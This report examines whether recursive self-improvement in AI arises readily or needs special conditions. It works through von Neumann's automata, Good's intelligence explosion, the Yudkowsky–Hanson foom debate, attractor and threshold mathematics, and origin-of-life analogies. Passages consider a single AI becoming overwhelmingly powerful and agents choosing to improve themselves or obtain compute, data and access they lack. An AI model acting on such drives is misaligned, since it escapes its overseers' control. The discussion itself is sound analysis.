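# Does recursive self-improvement arise naturally, or does it need special conditions?

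## What recursive self-improvement means and how the dispute arose

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability help produce its next gains. The term comes from writing about artificial intelligence, where the system is usually an AI model or a line of successive models. The gains that matter are in the work of building AI, such as programming, running experiments, and deciding what to try next. Humans may still take part. A company whose current model writes some of the code that trains its next model already has a feedback loop, though it may be weak.

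People who agree that such loops exist disagree about how easily they form and how far they go. Some think that anything that keeps improving will eventually reach recursive self-improvement. Others compare it to a nuclear weapon, which works only if its builders get many things right.

### Four kinds of improvement

Most improvement involves no feedback loop. When programmers rewrite a chess program to judge positions better, the program plays better chess, but that doesn't make their next change any easier.

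A system can also improve its own output without improving its ability. If a chatbot drafts a letter, lists the draft's faults and writes a second version, the letter improves, but the chatbot's first draft tomorrow will be no better than today's, however many times it revises in between.

Recursive self-improvement occurs when a system improves the process that improves it. Suppose a coding model speeds up the software that trains AI models, and its developers use that software to train a successor. The successor is a better programmer, so it finds speed-ups that its predecessor missed, and the developers use those to train the next model. This is still recursive self-improvement even if an engineer checks every change and rejects half of them.

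Even if each AI model helps build the next, progress may or may not accelerate. Suppose each new model is twice as able as the last on some agreed measure, the staff and computers stay the same, and the first doubling takes twelve months. Each model saves its developers some work on the next one, but each doubling also takes more work than the one before because developers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the savings exceed the added work, the doublings might take twelve months, then nine, then seven. If the two cancel out, every doubling takes twelve months, and capability grows at a constant percentage rate. If the added work exceeds the savings, the doublings might take twelve months, then fifteen, then nineteen, so progress slows even though AI helps at every step. Only the first case is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of AI capability rises with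 no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

### How an AI model is built and improved

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, is a network of simple computing units whose behaviour is determined by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the network and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Post-training then turns the result into something people can use. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behaviour that scores well.

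A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so coming up with an excellent idea for improving AI doesn't make the model itself more capable. A person or other software has to test the idea and build it into the training of another model. The "self" in today's recursive self-improvement is therefore usually a family of models and the company that trains them, and each round of improvement depends on that company's code, computers and decisions.

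Developers can make the next model better in several ways. They can use more compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. They can gather or generate better data. They can improve the software around the model, which lets it run programs, check its own results and hand work to other copies. Good tools let a model do far more with the same parameters. Developers can also find better algorithms, which raise algorithmic efficiency by reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700.

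Better algorithms come mostly from trial and error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building AI into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A model can therefore contribute to its successors at many points, but at each of them the work may still have to wait for computing power or a human decision.

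### Von Neumann, Good and Yudkowsky

The question of whether machines could build better machines is older than the term "recursive self-improvement". In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered a puzzle about automata, abstract machines that follow fixed rules. He reasoned in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that if machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read and carry out that description. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and complexity should fall with each generation of machines. Von Neumann called this a "degenerating tendency". Yet organisms reproduce without losing complexity, and over long stretches of evolution complexity has even grown.

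Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing a machine with three parts. One part builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another copies instructions without interpreting them. The third, a control unit, runs the builder, then the copier, puts the copied instructions inside the new machine and releases it. The whole assembly reproduces when it is given a description of itself. This avoids a regress because the machine uses the same instructions twice, reading them to build the offspring and copying them for the offspring to carry. He compared the instructions to a gene.

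This work led to the idea of a critical level of complexity. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university course notes, recounts how von Neumann, lecturing at the University of Illinois in 1949, dismissed self-copying alone as trivial because crystals do it. He wanted to find the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection becomes possible. Machines below that level can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

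That is an early case for special conditions, though it concerns complexity rather than ability. A machine that copies itself perfectly is no better at building than its parent. Von Neumann also placed his automaton in a reservoir where every part it needed floated in large numbers. When the builder makes something more complicated than itself, it follows a longer set of instructions, so the extra complexity has to come from outside the builder.

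Most later writers start from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make.

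Good began with a machine already far beyond every human at everything, which leaves open how anyone would build one and whether a lesser machine would set anything off. His premises also don't justify the word "unquestionably", because each machine might design a better one but need more effort each time. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

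Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, is credited with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and possibly inventing it. He was using it by 2001 and had in mind a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008, he argued that if a process can make significant progress in developing other processes, turning it on itself should make it either "flatline, or FOOM", his word for a sudden leap in ability. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected a slow accumulation of many improvements.

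The comparison to a nuclear chain reaction also belongs to this period. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a later survey, calls it common and cites Yudkowsky's writing from 2008. In that use, the chain reaction illustrated how fast self-improvement would proceed once it had started, rather than how hard it would be to start.

### What writers mean by the term now

People have since come to use the term in different ways. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that people agree on only one point, which is that recursive self-improvement involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback. The programmer Willison (2026) files posts on his blog under the term, which he describes as "when AI systems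 help train their successors".

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, defines recursive self-improvement much more strictly. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he requires a closed loop in which models keep producing further models, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the process continues without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert doubts that AI development will meet these conditions. He instead sees what he calls "lossy self-improvement," in which models become central to their own development but friction reduces the gains.

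Anthropic uses a different strict definition, based on autonomy. In *When AI builds itself*, the term refers to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human involvement, and the company adds that "we are not there yet". Four weeks earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported Anthropic's early signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research and called that recursive self-improvement. Although the facts had not changed, someone who read both could fairly have concluded in May that recursive self-improvement had begun and in June that it had not.

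Lambert's test and Anthropic's can also give different results. A company could hand every step of development to AI and still see its doubling times lengthen from twelve months to fifteen and then nineteen, or keep humans in charge of every important decision and see them shorten. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their models and separate the ideas it combines. Their "R&D automatability" holds when AI can, unaided, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not anyone has replaced the researchers. They distinguish this from self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Few people who use the phrase mean this mathematical extreme. In looser use, it means very fast, accelerating growth in AI capability driven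 by AI's own research.

This report uses the term in its inclusive sense, which covers any improvement in which a system's gains feed back into its next gains, with or without people in the loop and whether or not the gains accelerate. A loop that starts and then dies out counts in this sense, but not under Lambert's definition. The drawback is that the inclusive sense excludes very little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind, and that AI has had it for a long time. Finding a loop is therefore not very informative until someone measures how strong it is.

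### The exchange on LessWrong

Commenters expressed both views in an early-2020s thread on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of AI risk. The thread was about artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One commenter compared building it to building a nuclear weapon, and wrote that recursive self-improvement is "something nature doesn't 'want' to do" and won't work without the right conditions.

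The commenter who made this claim also listed the conditions that were missing. AI techniques were scattered across thousands of papers, often with hand-made modifications that only specialists knew about, and a machine would need them as standard parts it could recombine. It would also need a huge and varied set of test tasks, including designing a better AI, with scoring that rewarded systems for applying what they had learned to unfamiliar problems. For hardware, the commenter guessed at a model of ten trillion parameters, which meant about $33 million of chips for one cluster, and many clusters to run rival designs side by side. The commenter admitted that the number was arbitrary, but reasoned that small efforts would achieve nothing, just as too little fissionable material will not explode however well the laboratory is arranged.

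Another commenter disagreed, calling recursive self-improvement "absolutely an attractor state for all systems that undergo improvement". An attractor is roughly a state that a changing system approaches from many different starting points. The first commenter quickly conceded, adding only that the claim was hard to reconcile with past failures to achieve meaningful self-improvement.

The defender of the attractor view then also conceded that an attractor may not be simple to reach, and that this one "still needs the right setup". According to this argument, the hard part is that improvements to the system have to cause further improvements, and in the early stages they don't, because humans are making all of them. This means that a system can improve for years through steady human effort without any recursive self-improvement.

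The nuclear comparison had opened the thread as a reason for doubt, but the first commenter replied that it could also be a reason to expect success once the materials were cheap. The missing ingredient, the commenter suggested, may have been the fast chips on which modern AI runs. If industry had begun selling fissionable material by the gram before anyone took the bomb seriously, people would have experimented with it, built devices that multiplied neutrons, and learned enough to make a self-sustaining reactor. From there, the commenter argued, the weapon would have been inevitable.

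By that point the two commenters nearly agreed. Both thought recursive self-improvement was likely and that it depended on real conditions. Neither had given a reason to expect the compounding returns that the attractor's defender assumed, or examined the phrase "all systems that undergo improvement." People have been improving hammers for thousands of years, and smiths use their tools to make better tools. Hammers therefore qualify if any feedback is enough for recursive self-improvement. But if the gains must accelerate without added outside help, hammers have never come close, and the claim about all systems is false.

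## What "attractor" and "special conditions" could each mean

"Attractor" has an exact meaning in mathematics, but people who apply it to recursive self-improvement usually mean something looser. "Special conditions" is even vaguer, since it could mean a single requirement or a long list of conditions that must be finely tuned. Most versions of the two views are compatible, though some contradict each other.

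### Attractors and basins

A marble released anywhere inside a round bowl rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting positions from which the marble ends up there, in this case everywhere inside the rim. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares a basin to land where all the surface water drains to the lowest point.

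More exactly, an attractor is a set of states that a system stays in once it is there and approaches over time if it starts close enough. No smaller part of the set has both of these properties. The attractor may be a single point, as with the marble, or a repeating cycle, as with a pendulum clock that returns to its regular swing after a nudge. The basin contains every starting state that leads to the attractor.

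A system can be balanced without being at an attractor. A marble placed on a hilltop stays put, but the slightest push sends it away. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) uses marbles on a landscape to explain the standard test for whether a balance point is an attractor. If the rate of change of x is f(x), the balance points are where f(x) is zero. If f slopes downwards at such a point, x falls after a small push up and rises after a small push down, so it returns. If f slopes upwards, x moves further away after a small push.

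Mathematicians have never fully agreed on a definition of "attractor". Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several and proposed one that requires only some chance, however small, that a randomly chosen start will end up at the attractor. Under any of these definitions, an attractor can have a tiny basin, and the world may not be in it. For the LessWrong commenter's claim about "all systems that undergo improvement" to hold, an attractor would have to exist and its basin would have to include every improving system.

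### Endless growth and high plateaus

Capability that grows without limit never settles at any state, so it isn't approaching an attractor in the strict sense. One of Milnor's examples is a rule that adds 1 to a number at every step. The rule has an attractor only if the number line includes a "point at infinity".

Occasionally that addition makes sense. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of runaway growth, considers an AI system whose average time between mistakes rises to infinity. The same system's share of correct answers reaches 100 per cent, an ordinary state. It would be completely reliable at the tasks in question but might still be bad at others.

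Capability that grows very fast and then levels off can approach an attractor. Forethought describes this with a growth term and a damping term that starts small and eventually grows to match it. Capability plateaus where the two cancel. The plateau might be due to the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, or to weaknesses in the AI that began the process. These limits may take effect at different levels of capability, so two intelligence explosions could end with very different abilities.

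The growth rate can also settle while capability keeps rising. If every cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time and adds a fixed percentage, growth approaches a steady exponential. Anyone who calls recursive self-improvement an attractor therefore has to specify what settles. It could be the level of capability, its growth rate, or how people organise AI research, with AI systems doing more and more of the work. The commenter on LessWrong probably meant something like the last.

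### What the attractor view could claim

One possible claim is only that the loop keeps itself going once it has started. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) finds that, for coding programs that modify themselves, this depends on which changes a program can reach. The gains shrink if that set of changes is fixed and quality has an upper limit, but improvement may run away if each change brings new ones within reach. This can happen even when the underlying model's parameters are frozen, because the program can still give itself better tools.

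Another claim is that many different development paths lead people to build the loop. A company that wants a better programming assistant, a chip designer who wants help laying out circuits, and a university that wants to automate its experiments could all end up using AI to improve AI without having planned to. Of the claims, this is the closest to the idea of a large basin. It could be true even if the resulting loops were weak and soon faded.

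People may also mean that capable agents would choose to improve themselves, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Levels of AI Self Improvement*, for example, describes an AI that prefers small changes to itself but might risk large ones if threatened. An agent that wants to improve itself may still be unable to, and developers can build a self-improvement loop around a model without that goal.

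### What "special conditions" could mean

The simplest kind of condition is a threshold, where some quantity has to exceed a certain value but can be any amount above it. Researchers disagree about which quantity matters. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds on von Neumann's critical level of complexity and proposes a threshold in a system's access to itself. The researchers argue that to improve itself completely and autonomously, a system would have to form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that current language models can do this. But their condition applies to a machine working alone. In a company, engineers already have the model's design and can make the changes that the model can't.

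*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the threshold by the strength of the feedback loop rather than a particular level of capability. In this model, small gains grow over successive cycles when the feedback from AI outweighs the rising difficulty of research, which makes the loop's reproduction number greater than 1. A company below the threshold can still progress quickly by spending more, and one that has just crossed it may see nothing unusual.

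Another view is that many parts must be present together, and that more of one can't make up for the lack of another. The forum commenter's list of standard components, test tasks and chips is an example. Von Neumann combined this requirement with a threshold when he said that above the critical size, the building of machines by machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026) argued that "all the pieces are in place" to automate the engineering side of AI development. It described original research ideas as less certain, predicting that models would produce them if scaling trends continued. Someone who thinks the loop needs both engineering and original ideas could accept all of this and still say a part was missing.

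The most demanding view is that only a narrow range of parameter values works, so values can be too high as well as too low. Mathematical models of explosive growth mostly don't behave like this. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if capability I always grows at a rate of at least aI^p, where a is a positive constant, it becomes infinite in finite time whenever p is greater than 1. If growth is no faster than aI^p and p is 1 or less, capability doesn't become infinite in finite time. The explosion therefore requires p to be above a threshold rather than within a narrow range.

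In the simplest version of this model, where growth equals aI^p, steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge". Yudkowsky relied on similar reasoning when he argued that self-improvement would either fizzle out or take off. Forethought points out that the knife-edge partly comes from the choice of formula, and that other plausible formulas allow growth that accelerates without becoming infinite in finite time. Even so, the need for fine-tuning is a poor argument against rapid growth in particular, because in the simplest models steady growth needs more fine-tuning than rapid growth does.

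### An attractor behind a threshold

A short equation shows how an attractor and a necessary threshold can coexist:

dx/dt = x(x − c)(K − x)

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is its rate of change, c is a threshold and K is a high plateau. Let c = 0.3 and K = 1. If x starts at 0.2, its rate of change is 0.2 × (−0.1) × 0.8 = −0.016, so x falls. Because it stays below 0.3, it keeps falling towards 0. If x starts at 0.4, the rate is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024, so x rises and keeps rising towards 1.

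The balance points are 0, 0.3 and 1, where the slopes of the right-hand side are −0.3, 0.21 and −0.7. The negative slopes make 0 and 1 attractors, while the positive slope makes 0.3 an unstable point between them. It is therefore true both that the high plateau is an attractor and that the system will never get there unless it first passes 0.3.

They could still disagree about how large c is. If c were 0.01, almost any starting value would lead to the plateau, and if it were 0.9, very few would. Progress is slow just above the threshold. x takes about 8 units of time to reach 0.9 from 0.4, but about 19 from 0.31.

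Ecologists use the same equation for animal populations that die out below a critical size, when too few animals are left to find mates or defend the group. For AI, it makes more sense to read x as the strength of AI's own contribution to progress than as its capability. At 0, humans make all the improvements, possibly very quickly. At 1, AI contributes as much as the research process allows. This contribution can shrink, for instance if a model is good at finding easy speed-ups and its developers have used them all. Reading x as capability is misleading because capability doesn't decay to zero. A company that stops all research today will still have its current model next year.

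The equation also leaves out human work on the system. Suppose that work adds a constant 0.01 to the rate of change. The lower resting point moves from 0 to about 0.04, and the threshold drops from 0.3 to about 0.25. If the work adds 0.02 instead, the lower resting point and the threshold both disappear, and x climbs to the plateau even from 0. So a threshold that would stop an unaided system may not stop one that gets steady human help.

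That climb would take more than a hundred units of time, most of them spent near 0.14. Anyone measuring AI's contribution during this period would find it small and nearly constant, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had settled there. The plateau may not be fixed, because Burtsev treats such ceilings as limits of a particular research approach, which a new architecture or training method could raise.

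### Forest fires, compound interest and the origin of life

A process can sustain itself for a while without being an attractor, which is a state that the system settles into. A forest fire, for example, keeps itself going because burning trees heat the trees next to them, but it ends when the fuel runs out. If anything is an attractor here, it is the burnt forest. The fire also needs fuel, oxygen and heat together, and the wood must be dry enough to catch. In a dry summer, many things can start a fire, such as lightning, a campfire or a fallen power line, while in a wet summer almost nothing can.

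Compound interest has feedback but no threshold. At 5 per cent a year, $10 grows at the same percentage rate as $10 million, and neither balance settles at a fixed value. Because the percentage rate doesn't rise as the balance grows, this isn't self-sustaining acceleration.

Now suppose that the bank charges $1,000 a year. A balance of $15,000 earns $750 and shrinks, while a balance of $25,000 earns $1,250 and grows. The fee creates a threshold at $20,000, but a balance above it still grows without approaching an attractor. Jafari and colleagues find a similar threshold in one of their models, in which a developer reinvests its capital. Even with strongly increasing returns, investment runs away only if the capital starts above a critical level.

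The origin of life is a closer comparison, because scientists have long disagreed about whether it was a lucky accident or nearly inevitable. Solé and De Domenico describe a way of estimating its probability by multiplying the chances of each requirement, so every added requirement makes life look less likely. A long list of parts can make recursive self-improvement look hopeless in the same way.

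Their own example of molecular handedness shows that multiplying chances can give the wrong answer when feedback links the parts. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each kind. If every unit in a chain of 20 took its form at random, the chance of an all-left chain would be about one in a million. But in a model where each form helps to make more of itself, any small imbalance grows until one form has taken over, and uniform chains become normal. This model uses the equation above with c set to one half, apart from a constant that sets the speed. The parts needed for AI are linked too, since better coding models help developers build test tasks and the same companies buy the chips.

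In chemical models, self-sustaining networks also become almost inevitable past a threshold. In these networks, called autocatalytic sets, molecules speed up the reactions that produce one another. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) argues that as a mixture's molecules become more numerous and complex, the probability that it contains such a set approaches 1. The threshold is fairly low. In the simulations of *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, each molecule had to speed up only one or two reactions on average, even with millions of types of molecule.

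The required level depends on the definition, though. According to *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization*, it is much higher if every helper molecule must already exist when a reaction first needs it. The usual definition lets some reactions run slowly without help until the network makes the missing molecule. Similarly, a definition of recursive self-improvement could require a fully autonomous AI loop from the start, or it could let people do the missing steps until AI can take them over.

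A self-sustaining network would still have been a long way from a cell. Early copying molecules also had to avoid losing their information to errors. In Solé and De Domenico's simplest model, a molecule that copies itself twice as fast as its rivals disappears if more than half of its copies contain a mistake. *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life* (2024) argues that even the simplest genetic life is too complex to have arisen in a single transition and must have required a cascade of them. If so, each stage could have had its own attractor and its own conditions. These are models, however, and scientists can't work out from the only known origin of life how often chemistry fails to get that far.

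### Which claims conflict

The clearest conflict is between the claim that many development paths lead to the loop and the claim that only a narrow range of parameters produces it. Most other pairs of claims are compatible, or conflict only under further assumptions. Burtsev recommends measuring how much a better AI raises later research productivity, how much of the gain reaches the next system, how long each cycle takes and how quickly research gets harder. Measuring how fast AI improves won't settle much, because extra spending can produce the same curve as a strong loop.

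| Attractor claim | Special-conditions claim | Do they conflict? | Evidence that would bear on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once started, the loop keeps itself going | A threshold must be crossed | No. A fire needs enough heat to start and then supplies its own. | Whether a gain in AI ability leads to larger or smaller gains over successive cycles |
| Once started, the loop keeps itself going | Many parts must be present together | Only if the loop uses up or outgrows a part that it can't replace | What happens to progress when one input, such as compute for experiments, stays fixed |
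| Once started, the loop keeps itself going | Only a narrow range of parameters works | Only if growth pushes the system out of that range | Whether the loop's strength holds steady as capability rises |
| Many development paths lead to the loop | A threshold must be crossed | Only if most paths stall below the threshold | Whether developers using different methods all see AI's contribution increase |
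| Many development paths lead to the loop | Many parts must be present together | Only if people have little other reason to build the parts | Which parts already exist because they are useful for something else |
| Many development paths lead to the loop | Only a narrow range of parameters works | Yes, unless something steers the different paths into that range | How much the feedback weakens when companies change their methods, staffing or compute |
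| Capable agents choose to improve themselves | A threshold must be crossed | No. An agent may try and fail. | Whether attempts by weaker systems fade while those by stronger systems build on one another |
| Capable agents choose to improve themselves | Many parts must be present together | No. An agent could try to obtain the missing parts. | Whether agents can get the compute, data and access that they lack |
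| Capable agents choose to improve themselves | Only a narrow range of parameters works | No, though most attempts would fail | How often attempts fail, and whether agents learn from the failures |

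## The argument from evolution, brains and technology

Much of the historical argument about recursive self-improvement comes from a dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, who argued for several weeks in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men expected AI to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected broader, slower growth, in which the world economy might come to double every month or so, with many AI systems and companies sharing the gains.

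### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky began with the idea that evolution and human thought are both optimisation processes, meaning that they search a huge space of possible designs and find the rare ones that do something well. Jumbling the parts of a car at random would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, or even a cart. Natural selection finds working designs by keeping the genes of organisms that reproduce successfully, and engineers find them by thinking.

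His next premise was that each new process searched faster than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a longer report on the same argument, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that a mutation that improves an animal's fitness by 3 per cent needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Writing and science also made human thought more productive by letting people build on what others had worked out.

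Yudkowsky argued that the deepest layer of the process hardly changed in all this time. Natural selection shaped the human brain, people used their brains to develop science, science produced knowledge of gravity, and engineers used that knowledge to build bridges. People have improved their bridges, their knowledge and their scientific methods, but they still have the same basic brain as the first farmers. The way evolution works has mostly stayed the same too. It produced cats, which are far more complicated than the rules of mutation and selection, but cats didn't change those rules. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, which made evolution a better search process. They were so rare and powerful that biologists divide the history of life around them.

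An AI could remove this limit. If its developers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, they can build the answer into the AI, which then tackles the next problem with a better memory. Writing a chess program, by contrast, would solve an outside problem and leave the AI's own abilities unchanged. Developers could use the AI's answers to improve every other part of its thinking too.

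Yudkowsky compared the change to a man pushing a wheelbarrow. If the man walks at a constant speed, the distance he covers grows linearly, but if his speed were proportional to the distance already covered, it would grow exponentially. Human knowledge already compounds somewhat like this, since discoveries lead to other discoveries, but the brains making them don't improve. Yudkowsky expected growth to be much faster once the brains improved too.

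### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) distinguishes several causes of jumps in progress. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, so some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky guessed that human intelligence arose in a similar way. Our ancestors' skill at modelling one another may have led to better models of themselves, then to language, politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He admitted that no one can tell from fossils whether this order is right.

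A cycle is more regular, because the output of a step feeds back into the same step. His example was the first nuclear reactor, in which neutrons from split atoms went on to split others. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did for physics. Evolution's nearest equivalent may be the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because it could make far more kinds of protein than it first made.

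One insight may lead to others, but each improvement has to be new. Nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful. Yudkowsky noted that self-improving AI would have the same difficulty, since a programmer can't apply the same speed-up to the same line of code repeatedly.

Yudkowsky calls a process recursive when it improves the thing that does the improving, as in the example of the AI's memory. This report uses a broader sense, in which farming and writing count as feedback because they helped people make further inventions. They weren't recursive in Yudkowsky's sense, because they didn't change the brain.

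Cascades are some evidence against the view that improvement naturally leads to recursion. By Yudkowsky's account, the cascade that produced human intelligence never started in chimpanzees, although they are close relatives of humans under the same natural selection. If so, steady improvement wasn't enough to start it.

### Why he doubted a smooth middle course

Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would either stall or take off, with only a narrow gap in between, rested partly on the fossil record. If better brains had become much harder to find, evolution should have slowed down as brains improved, but he saw no sign of this. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, not a hundred times.

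Evolution, a search process that wasn't getting any smarter, had produced better brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Those brains had then produced technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace, without getting any better themselves. Yudkowsky concluded that if an AI's discoveries also improved the AI, growth should be faster than in either case, unless the AI was too weak to get started. He acknowledged that the pattern might change completely beyond the range that history covers, or that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns that evolution had not.

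The fossil evidence is weaker than it looks. The time evolution took to produce human intelligence is a poor measure of difficulty, because conditions may have favoured intelligence unusually strongly in our ancestors. Our lineage was also bound to be one in which evolution succeeded, because otherwise nobody would be here to discuss it. Brains also grew as they improved, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better design from those of more tissue. In *New report*, a notice about his 2013 report, Yudkowsky suggested that brain growth shows that extra brain tissue became more useful to survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring had improved. He warned against using this growth to infer how intelligence rises with brain size.

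Other evidence is mixed. Unless someone improves the software, chess programs need exponentially more computing power to keep gaining rating points at a steady rate. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet it's doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Yudkowsky listed these cases himself and concluded that no single law governs the returns to thinking. He wanted a model of the underlying causes that would fit all of them.

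His 2013 report also sets out the case for each possible outcome. In a "fizzle", the gain from thinking grows only with the logarithm of the thought invested, so reinvesting the gains adds less and less and progress soon stops. In an "explosion", the AI uses its gains directly to make its mind larger, faster or better designed. In "combustion", the intermediate case, growth compounds at a fairly steady rate. The world economy has behaved roughly like that for many decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that combustion requires a narrow range of conditions. Yudkowsky replies that the economy runs on human brains, and that bureaucracy holds it back in ways that wouldn't affect an AI. That might explain why the economy hasn't exploded, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would be free of limits of its own, such as slow experiments or a shortage of chips.

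### Hanson's objections

Hanson mainly objected that anyone can invent a concept such as "optimisation power" and fit a story to it. He thought people should rely on concepts that researchers had already tested on related problems, which for the growth of broad abilities meant concepts from economics. Economists have spent decades working out which changes raise the growth rate of a whole economy and which only raise its level of output.

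Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), counts only three changes in the last few million years that raised the growth rate substantially: the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. Dozens of other factors came and went without that effect. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so Hanson wanted a specific reason to expect it to be one of the rare exceptions.

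Hanson also noticed that the gains had spread more widely each time. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, while farming and industry had many winners. He attributed this to information leaking more easily between competitors, and thought the accelerations came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. This counts against a single AI getting far ahead of everyone else, but it isn't an argument against feedback.

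Hanson also objects that intelligence is a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only some tasks. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that industry and living things improve through lots of small changes, and he expects intelligence to do the same. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he applies this to growth rates, arguing that the economy's doubling time has stayed fairly steady because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy. If no single part of a mind matters much, an AI that improves one part gets little help improving the rest.

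Yudkowsky replied, borrowing a point from the economist Robert Lucas, that well-tested trends can break when their causes change. For years unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But when the US central bank allowed more inflation to exploit this, employers and workers came to expect it and the relationship shifted. Similarly, the steady improvement of computer chips reflects what human engineers can do. Yudkowsky imagined engineers who thought a million times faster, completing a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He thought it absurd that they would still need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips.

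He is right that the old trend wouldn't hold. But the example is about thinking, and chips also need factories and tests that take time however fast the engineers think. The example doesn't show how much faster the whole process would become.

Yudkowsky thought the sharing of gains depended on whether one party could use another's improvements. Countries that fall behind can catch up by importing technology, but chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so humans kept pulling further ahead. AI systems might resemble either case. By 2013 the fast progress of open-source chess programs, which borrowed freely from one another, had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

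Neither side had much data. Hanson called his three accelerations a "useful if weak" guide, and three events can't rule out a fourth of a different kind. But they do show that adding a new kind of feedback usually leaves the overall growth rate roughly unchanged.

### Engelbart's tools

Hanson looked for a real case in which people had used tools to improve their tools. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that would keep its inventions to itself and use them to invent better ones until it could dominate most industries. He argued that Douglas Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

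Engelbart's tools were good candidates for runaway improvement, if tools that improve tools tend to produce it. He had seen earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and he had a skilled team that used its own inventions. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools don't seem to have made its members dramatically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought that a demonstration of modern software wouldn't have helped them much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

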